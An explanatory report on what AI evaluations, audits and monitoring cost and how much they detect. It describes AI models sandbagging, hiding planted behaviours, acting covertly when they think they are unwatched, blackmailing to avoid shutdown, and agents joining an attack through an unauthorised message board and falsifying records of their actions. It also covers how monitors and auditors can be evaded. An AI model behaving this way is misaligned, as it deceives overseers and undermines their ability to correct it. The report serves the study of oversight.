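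For cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, for example, they rated the potential harm to third parties as high, because an official risk register lists it as catastrophic. They rated the specialised skill required as medium, because an analyst earns about $122,000 a year. They also rated the cost of verification as medium, because it requires inspections and simulations. In that industry, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and the public bodies judge it.

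Verification cost matters in this scheme because a private auditor has most reason to economise on expensive checks. A careless auditor is likely to be found out if outsiders can easily repeat her test, but when the test requires weeks inside the company, nobody can readily tell whether she did it properly. Her independence then matters more than her efficiency. This supports Stein and colleagues, who prefer public examiners for deep tests of models and would leave black-box tests and audits of management and security to a private market. The argument for public examiners would be weaker if better tools made deep tests easier to repeat.

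But the evidence for this role is thin. Stein and colleagues measured verification cost by how invasive an audit is, not in money. With nine cases and seven factors, they can't separate the effect of cost from that of danger or secrecy, since nuclear plants and aircraft score high on several factors at once. They also define their index of how critical an industry is in two ways. The chart of their results combines verification cost with three other factors, but the note under their list of factors leaves verification cost out.

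Their recommendation would split an AAL-2 audit between private auditors, who would study the release checklists and interview staff, and government examiners, who would test the model with its safeguards removed. That could bring back abstraction errors, since nobody would see the whole company. A lead examiner with access to both sets of findings would reduce the risk.

The British and American institutes have evidently managed to hire specialists, though Brundage and colleagues warn that governments may struggle to do so. They also expect governments would have to take part at AAL-4, to enforce the rules and handle national security information.

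Governments would still need experts if auditing were private. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to judge whether each applicant's methods were good enough for a licence and notice when those methods had become obsolete. On the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether federal agencies have the expertise to oversee AI. An agency that couldn't examine a model itself would have trouble identifying incompetent auditors.

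## What checks cost now, and whether they are getting cheaper

Private auditors and government examiners both need computing power, test questions and specialists. Computing has become much cheaper for any given level of performance, but evaluators still spend more on it each year because new models use much more of it. Specialists' time isn't getting cheaper.

### Falling prices and rising bills

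A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on dozens of models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. One benchmark consists of graduate-level science questions, one of competition mathematics problems, and one of real software bugs to fix.

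The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. The estimated factor is 5.3 for the science questions and 11.7 for the mathematics. For the software bugs it is 4.7, but that estimate is much weaker because it comes from only 13 data points, and the price may not have fallen at all. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for most of the rest.

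Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because the best model keeps changing. Newer models are larger, and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more computing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computing becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the best score costs ten times as much.

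Suppose testing this year's best model costs $1,000. In a year, an evaluator could test a cheaper model with the same score for $100 to $200, but testing the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Falling prices therefore help a consumer group that tests everyday products more than a regulator that wants to test every new flagship model.

The regulator can't solve this by waiting for prices to fall. Cottier (2025) estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, while the price of a given level of AI ability falls 9- to 900-fold annually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a slower fall, partly because they count all the tokens that reasoning models use. At either rate, a price drop that makes it cheap to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack also makes it cheap to use the model for one.

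### What it costs to test an agent

Agents are expensive to test because they call a model at every step, and a task may take dozens of steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They made 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. Their software spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

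The average varied by benchmark, from $13 a run for the cheapest to over $450 for the most expensive, a set of tasks on live websites. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the website tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On the website tasks, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

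Other benchmarks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through a set of software tasks at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. A single evaluation costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

Grading adds to the cost of a test. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web searching, the models' answers cost about $1,812 to collect and $1,131 to grade with other AI models, at the higher of the prices considered. Grading was 38% of the total.

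All these prices are for a single run, but agents' results vary from run to run. Hugging Face cites a customer service agent whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on eight runs in a row. Running Kapoor and colleagues' full evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000. Finding rare faults takes even more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts, which would cost $30,000 at $10 each.

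### Short tests that miss abilities

Evaluators can save money by stopping an agent after a fixed number of tokens, but they may then underestimate what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, gave agents far more tokens than usual for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, with a limit of 50 million tokens, each attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

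Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, for example, going from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. The best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours when given 50 million. On a healthcare benchmark, however, extra tokens made no difference.

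AISI's attempts cost $10 on average and used at most 50 million tokens each, which implies a price of at least 20 cents per million tokens. At that price, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost at least $200. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost $10,000 at AISI's average, but at least $200,000 if every attempt used a billion tokens.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a full run that cost roughly $20,000. Epoch then made further attempts with bigger budgets and different setups, which raised the total cost to more than $220,000 and the number of problems solved to five.

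Marking these answers costs very little, because the models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify them. But writing in Lean is more work for the models. One proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. An evaluator who asks about weapons has no equivalent of Lean, so they have to pay a specialist to read the answers.

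### A shortage of hard tests and people to write them

Evaluators also need tasks that the best models can't already do. METR (2026) enlarged its set of software tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

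Long tasks are expensive because someone has to write them and, ideally, someone else has to do them. If three specialists each spend a 40-hour week on a task at $100 an hour, timing it costs $12,000. Timing 31 such tasks would cost $372,000 before any model attempted them. Epoch AI says payments to mathematicians are the main cost of another of its benchmarks, a collection of open mathematics problems.

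Testing an AI system's hacking skills may require buying material on a black market. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test based on serious, unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

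Good tests also need replacing as their questions get solved. By October 29, two months after the Erdős benchmark came out, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). The fixed cost of a check, F in the earlier formula, therefore recurs whenever models improve enough to exhaust the questions.

Money can't always make up for poor access. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a cap on its use. If the cap were a million tokens an hour, one 50-million-token attempt would take more than two days.

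Paying people to try to break a system's safeguards, known as red-teaming, is another large expense. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot protected by its new filters. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 an hour, because most participants won nothing. Hiring people for the same number of hours at $100 an hour would have cost $370,000, and weapons specialists may charge more.

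A company audit needs an even wider range of people. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The guidelines also recommend that auditors examine the incentives inside AI companies.

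### Evaluators' budgets and developers' spending

METR had an operating budget of about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala, a service that collects data on nonprofits. This understates its resources, since METR doesn't pay for many of the tokens it uses. The whole budget would cover 14 to 27 light audits of a company at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate.

AISI is much larger, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. DSIT, the government department that runs AISI, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024.

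A developer at the FRONTIER Act's upper spending threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. METR's budget is about 0.25% of that, the American allocation was about 0.3%, and AISI's funding is about 2.6% (at $1.30 to the pound). Each of these organisations examines several developers.

METR has shown that a small evaluator can still examine AI systems in depth if companies cooperate. It studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risk that AI agents could operate without their developers' knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, one researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents.

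Evaluators could also save each other money by publishing the full record of a run instead of only a score, as Hugging Face points out.

### What compliance costs a small firm

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of complying with the law. Its figures are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of checking the most advanced models. They are useful for estimating small firms' costs, because the duties for high-risk systems apply to firms of every size, with some simplifications for the smallest.

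The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A firm might also have to create a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and testing its products, if it didn't already have one. The consultants who worked on the estimate put the cost of creating one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

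The cost to a small firm therefore depends mostly on whether it already has such procedures. If it does, complying and verifying might cost €9,000 to €14,500 for one system. If it starts from nothing, the first year could cost as much as €416,000. For a firm with annual sales of €2 million, the first range is less than 1% of sales and the second figure is 21%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in 2021 that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. The consultants replied that many firms already had a quality system and wouldn't have to pay for a new one.

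All these figures are forecasts made before the law existed, not measured costs. They do show why a flat cost is much harder on a small firm. For a company with sales of €2 billion, even the highest figure would be about 0.02% of sales.

### Running fewer tests

Evaluators pay for some computing that gives them no new information. On benchmarks of short questions, researchers have cut the computing a hundredfold or more and still ranked models in nearly the same order, because a few well-chosen questions account for most of the differences between models. Hugging Face reports that the best method for agent benchmarks reduces the number of tasks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The remaining tasks are still long, and their results still vary from run to run.

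Evaluators can also stop a test once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free program that tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies and ends the test once that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without noticeably changing the scores. The saving depends on how many runs the evaluator planned. It would probably be smaller for rare failures, because the program requires extra data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. The model that helped with nine of 5,000 weapons requests, for example, did so 0.18% of the time.

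*EarlyEval* proposes shortening individual runs with software that predicts from an agent's early steps whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough.

### AI systems that run the audit

Reading the results of a test may be harder than producing them. *Transect* (2026) notes that agents in long tests can write millions of tokens, and sometimes billions. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, which would take one person 25 years to read full-time.

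Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, uses AI models to run tests and read the results. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an office assistant that comes across evidence of fraud. One model then plays the user and makes up the replies of any tools the assistant tries to use. That model can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The model under test responds as if the situation were real. Another model reads the whole conversation and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour, and the researcher reads the worst cases. Anthropic tried 111 such situations on 14 models.

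The cost depends on the models' prices. Suppose a conversation has 30 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. The two models reread the growing conversation before every reply, for a total of about 930,000 tokens. The judge reads another 30,000. At the prices that Kapoor and colleagues list for GPT-5, $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the conversation costs about $1.50, and 111 of them cost about $170. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.1, all 111 cost about $1,850. Hidden reasoning would add to these figures, and discounts for rereading the same text would reduce them.

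A person would take about an hour and a half to read one of these conversations, so reading all 111 at $100 an hour would cost almost $17,000. The saving is largest when an evaluator runs the same situations on every new version of a model. It is smaller when an expert has to write new situations or confirm the judge's findings. Evaluators also have to ask whether the models behave the same way when a situation looks like a test, which METR is studying.

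### Screening everything cheaply

A developer that wants to monitor a system in use has to check every conversation, not just a sample of tests. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI models that it trains to recognise forbidden content. Running them on every conversation increased the cost of operating its models by about 23%. Anthropic later reduced the increase to about 1%, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

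The saving comes from using two stages. A very cheap check looks at all the traffic and passes anything doubtful to a more expensive one. If the cheap check costs s, the expensive one costs e, and a share q of conversations goes on to the expensive check, the average cost is

s + qe.

Suppose the cheap check adds 0.5% to the cost of every conversation, and the expensive one, run only on doubtful conversations, adds 23%. If 2% of conversations are doubtful, screening adds just under 1% on average. If 20% are doubtful, it adds 5.1%. The method therefore saves the most when nearly all traffic is clearly harmless.

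Anthropic's first stage needs little extra computation because it reads numbers that the model has already computed while producing its answer. This requires access to the inside of the model, so although it makes monitoring cheaper for the developer, a customer or regulator still has to rely on the developer to report what the classifiers find.

Human review remains expensive here too. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and its classifiers flag one in 10,000 for human review, reviewers must read 1,000 a day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for 21 people and costs about $3 million a year at $50 an hour. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to log less detail and concentrate monitoring on high-stakes uses, such as checks on loan applications.

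Companies that build products on other developers' models have similar costs. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats an estimate that testing can easily take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running language models. The paper gives no breakdown, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A customer may want to know that the model answering her is the one an auditor examined. An auditor with a copy of the model can check this by rerunning a sample of questions, which costs about as much as generating the original answers. A cryptographic proof allows the same check without giving anyone a copy.

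The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. Different weights would give a different code, so the developer can't secretly swap them later. When the model answers a question, the developer's computer turns the calculation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if the computer used the committed weights and did every step correctly. It then produces a short proof that they hold. The customer's computer can check the proof in seconds, using random tests that a false proof has almost no chance of passing. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

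Making the proof is the expensive part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that its method took just under 15 minutes to make a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a model can process the same text in less than a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long. At $2.50 an hour for the chip, each proof costs about 60 cents. Proving a random sample of 1,000 answers would cost around $600, but proving ten million answers a day would cost about $6 million a day. Proofs for the largest commercial models would cost more because those models have many more parameters.

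Sampling makes proofs affordable, provided that the developer has to record each answer before it knows which ones the auditor will choose.

Hardware can give a similar assurance with much less overhead. Some AI chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer. The chip computes a code from the software it has loaded and signs that code with the key, and an outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If the software also computes a code from the model's weights, the signed statement can identify the model. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical requests by less than 7%.

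But the outsider has to trust the manufacturer, and the developer usually has the machines in its own building. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a dishonest developer would have.

Neither method shows that a model is safe. A valid proof shows only that particular weights produced a particular output from a particular input. The developer may still have lied about its training data, switched off a separate filter, or given another customer a different model. The commitment to those weights is also of little use unless an auditor has examined them.

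### Prices by type of check

The prices below leave out the effort of getting access. The figures for proofs and for red-teaming at $100 an hour are calculations based on the examples above.

| Type of check | Price | Main cost left out | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, one agent | $13 to $450 on average (2025); about $9,500 for PaperBench (2026) | Repeats and new questions | Falling for a fixed score, rising for the best models |
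| Long agent test | About $10 per hacking attempt (2026); up to $300 per Erdős problem (2026) | Writing long tasks and timing people on them | Rising as tasks get longer |
| Expert red-team exercise | $55,000 in prizes for 3,700 hours (2025), or $370,000 at $100 an hour | Staff who run the exercise and judge the results | Depends on specialists' pay |
| Company audit | $300,000 to $600,000 if light, $1 million or more if deeper (2026 estimates) | The developer's staff time and any delay to a release | Depends on specialists' pay |
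| Continuous monitoring | About 1% of the cost of running the model, down from 23% (2026) | Human review of flagged cases | Falling for the computing |
| Cryptographic proof | About 60 cents per answer for a 13-billion-parameter model (2024) | An audit of the model itself | Too expensive for every answer, affordable for samples |

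## How much an inexpensive check can detect

At a cent per question, an evaluator can ask a chatbot 10,000 questions for $100. If every answer is safe, she has good evidence that the chatbot has no common fault, but she could easily have missed a rare one.

### What a clean result rules out

If a system fails in a share p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the cutoff is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

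The user who saw a chatbot refuse all twelve of her weapons requests can rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The shortcut gives 25% because it is less accurate for small numbers of tests. An auditor who sees no failures in 5,000 tests can rule out rates above 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

A fault that appears in one of every 100,000 uses would occur 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. An evaluator needs about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At one cent each, those tests cost $3,000, which a newspaper could afford. If each test is a $10 agent run, they cost $3 million, more than a third of METR's budget for 2025. A $3,000 budget would pay for only 300 agent runs, with a 0.3% chance of seeing the fault.

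Somebody also has to recognise the fault among 300,000 answers. If an AI grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms alongside roughly three real faults. Paying a person $100 an hour to review the flagged answers, at ten minutes each, would cost about $5,000, compared with $3,000 for the tests themselves at one cent each. If the grader also misses half of the real faults, the evaluator needs 600,000 tests to catch as many.

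The rule of three applies only if the tests are a random sample of real use. An evaluator who makes up her own questions doesn't have such a sample. The developer has one in its records of real conversations, but it may not share them.

### Looking where faults are likely

An evaluator who knows roughly where a fault lies can find it with far fewer tests. Suppose the one-in-100,000 fault appears only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total. It then appears in one in 1,000 chemistry conversations, so an evaluator who asks 3,000 chemistry questions has a 95% chance of seeing it. The questions cost $30 at a cent each, or $30,000 as agent runs at $10 each.

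The saving depends on guessing the subject correctly. If the fault appears only when people write in Welsh, 3,000 chemistry questions in English will not find it. An evaluator can also have an AI model search for the fault by writing questions, keeping those that almost trigger it and varying them. But if the search finds nothing, the rule of three cannot be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate, because the questions were not a sample of ordinary use.

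Evaluators can also save money by extrapolating from near misses. Suppose a grader scores 10,000 answers from 0 (harmless) to 10 (a serious fault), and 1,000 score at least 2, 100 score at least 4, and 10 score at least 6. If the number keeps falling tenfold with every two points, about one answer in 100,000 will score 10. The evaluator can then estimate the rate of a serious fault without having seen one, using a thirtieth of the tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it.

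Extrapolating from near misses assumes that serious faults are extreme versions of mild ones. If a model answers safely except when the input contains a particular phrase, and then misbehaves completely, there are no near misses to extrapolate from.

### Audits of models with planted faults

After an audit of a commercial model, nobody knows what the auditor missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and count how often auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. But a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test, so later researchers replaced the people with AI agents.

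Sheshadri and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which produced 56 models.

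The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until its own output reached 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, writing 25,000 tokens costs 25 cents, though rereading the conversation and running the model being audited cost extra. The auditor ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

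| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that writes the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

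The helpers were AI models that wrote many kinds of prompts. When the auditor had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

The averages combine faults with very different detection rates. With chat alone, the auditor noticed excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, seven runs would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the chance were 1 in 16, reaching 95% would take 47 runs and produce 470 guesses for somebody to check.

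Petri, Anthropic's free auditing software, shows how an inexpensive tool can narrow an auditor's search. Its default situations mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. Auditors given Petri's summaries detected models' deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they questioned the models only about a third as often, and detected the concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs.

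Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces, so real faults may be even harder to find. But they add that more capable agents might use the tools better.

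### False alarms

The *AuditBench* success rates don't include a penalty for wrong accusations. A run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, and every model had something to find.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four human auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test so that evaluators underestimate what a model can do. Another team had prepared the models. Two sandbagged on some tests. The other three were harmless and did their best, but had odd habits that might look suspicious.

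The auditors first spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. They therefore classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling every model harmless would have been right for three. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they found the missed sandbagger but still classified only two of the five correctly. At $100 an hour, the 240 hours would cost $24,000.

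Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate. The opposing team was also trying to fool the auditors, so the result applies better to a dishonest developer than to an accidental fault.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models sandbag, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of the others. It will flag four or five models that sandbag and 19 that don't, so about four in five flagged models will have been flagged wrongly. A regulator could not fine anyone on that evidence but could use it to decide which models to examine more closely.

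More encouragingly, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. They therefore recommend that developers do this before measuring dangerous abilities. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, but evaluators don't need that proof to find out what a model can do.

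### Whether auditors need to see inside the model

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to make a model fail, look for the cause of a failure, and retrain the model to bring out suppressed abilities. Training data and company documents also help her decide where to look.

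The later experiments support part of this argument. In the sandbagging game, the auditors got better evidence from reading the models' internal activity than from conversation, and the best evidence from retraining the models. An ordinary customer can't read a model's internal activity or retrain it. But the readings also produced false alarms, and the auditors had trouble judging how much to trust them.

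*AuditBench* reports less favourable results. On the easiest models, tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four points. With one such tool, the auditor found the bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but with either of two tools that only wrote prompts, it found the bias in 15. The auditor also failed to follow up good evidence. One tool pointed to the format of programming problems, which was close to a planted habit of cheating on programming tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

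These results don't show that a member of the public can audit a model as well as an insider. Sheshadri and colleagues count a tool as black-box if it doesn't use the model's internal activity, but their best black-box tools control the text around a conversation in ways that a chatbot's website doesn't allow. A developer could give outside auditors this kind of control without sharing the weights.

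Access to a model also doesn't reveal how its developer uses it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, observes that many risks depend on the developer's internal systems. It recommends continuous assessments of how developers monitor their agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor. An auditor with a copy of the model might still have to examine the developer's training systems to discover the attempt.

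### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so a test can reveal little about how it usually behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether thinking it was being tested changed its behaviour. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the share of cases in which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The original test had therefore understated the problem by almost half. The experiment requires editing the model's reasoning, which black-box access doesn't allow.

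Models that suspect they are being tested don't always say so in their written reasoning. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unstated test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition stated in the reasoning. These figures appear in a piece Apollo wrote with AVERI, an institute that promotes outside evaluation. Apollo wants access to models' internal activity for its own work, so the piece isn't a neutral source on how much access evaluators need. Its measurements do show that reading the written reasoning alone can miss most cases.

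Running more tests may not reveal a fault that a model suppresses whenever it recognises a test. Suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten. A fault that would otherwise appear once in 100,000 tests now appears once in a million, so the evaluator needs three million tests for about a 95% chance of seeing it. That costs $30,000 at one cent per test, or $30 million at $10 per test. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

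Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In July 2025, AISI criticised many tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In an Anthropic experiment, models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the models' other options. The result shows that a model can behave this way, but it provides very little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary use.

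Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results are less reliable for systems of several agents than for single models.

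### Companies that know what the check measures

A developer can improve a test score without improving its product. Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that people who know how they will be measured start working towards the measure. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, complain that some developers choose flattering tests or train their models to do well on particular tests. They mention Devin, a programming agent that had impressive results on a benchmark of software bugs but performed unevenly when people tried it. The gap doesn't prove Devin's makers tuned it to the benchmark, since a test that was too narrow would produce the same gap.

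*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates what happens when a company knows how an auditor will check it. The company reports a figure, such as the share of harmful posts it removes, to a regulator every six months for six years. An auditor verifies some of the twelve reports and learns the true figure each time, which is a generous assumption.

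If the company always exaggerates by five percentage points and bases its figure on 1,000 cases, the auditor catches it the first time she looks. So an auditor who checks every third report catches it on the third report, and one who checks only once, halfway through, catches it on the sixth.

A company that knows which reports an auditor will check can be honest in those and exaggerate in the rest. None of the auditing policies in the simulation caught such a company. One policy was designed to increase the number of audits after a suspicious result, but its audits never produced one. When the auditor chose four reports at random and kept her choice secret, she caught an exaggerating company in all 30 simulated runs. On average, she caught it at about the second report if it always exaggerated, and at about the third if it tried to guess which reports she would check. A regulator who wants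 to deter violations by committing to a number of inspections should therefore announce the number and keep the dates secret.

Small samples can also hide an exaggeration. The auditor has to allow for chance, so she accepts a difference of up to about 3 points in a figure based on 1,000 cases and about 10 points in one based on 100. Even if she checks every report, a five-point exaggeration will pass in a figure based on 100 cases, though not in one based on 1,000. A minimum sample size solves this, but it would also penalise a company that honestly had only 100 cases.

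Even accurate calculations can be misleading if a company can choose which one to report. In the simulation, a company had five defensible ways to calculate its figure, each with a typical error of four points. By always reporting the best result, it gained about 4.5 points on average.

Stricter auditing also leads to more false accusations against honest companies. With the usual margin for chance, an honest company failed each check about 5% of the time, so over four checks it had nearly a one-in-five chance of being falsely accused at least once. A wider margin reduced that chance to 6.5% or less, but it then took about nine months longer to detect the company that picked its best figure.

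Burnat and Davidson's simulation uses invented data, and its companies follow fixed rules without weighing profits against penalties. It can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that more frequent checks are useless against some kinds of evasion and that fairly simple changes to the rules can stop them.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The researchers who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face already knew that something had gone wrong. They had a cooperative developer, unredacted records and free computing, but they still had to leave much of the reading of those records to AI agents.

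OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one agent thought and did. Many ran to millions of tokens, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read. The investigators also had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. In six days at OpenAI, they talked in some depth to nine of its researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing. That sum alone is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a light audit of a whole company to cost.

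On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a much broader set, based on a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The check took little effort and was an effective test of whether the records were complete, but it couldn't detect messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere, and the investigators found signs of some.

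The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. Their software did overlook falsification by at least one agent.

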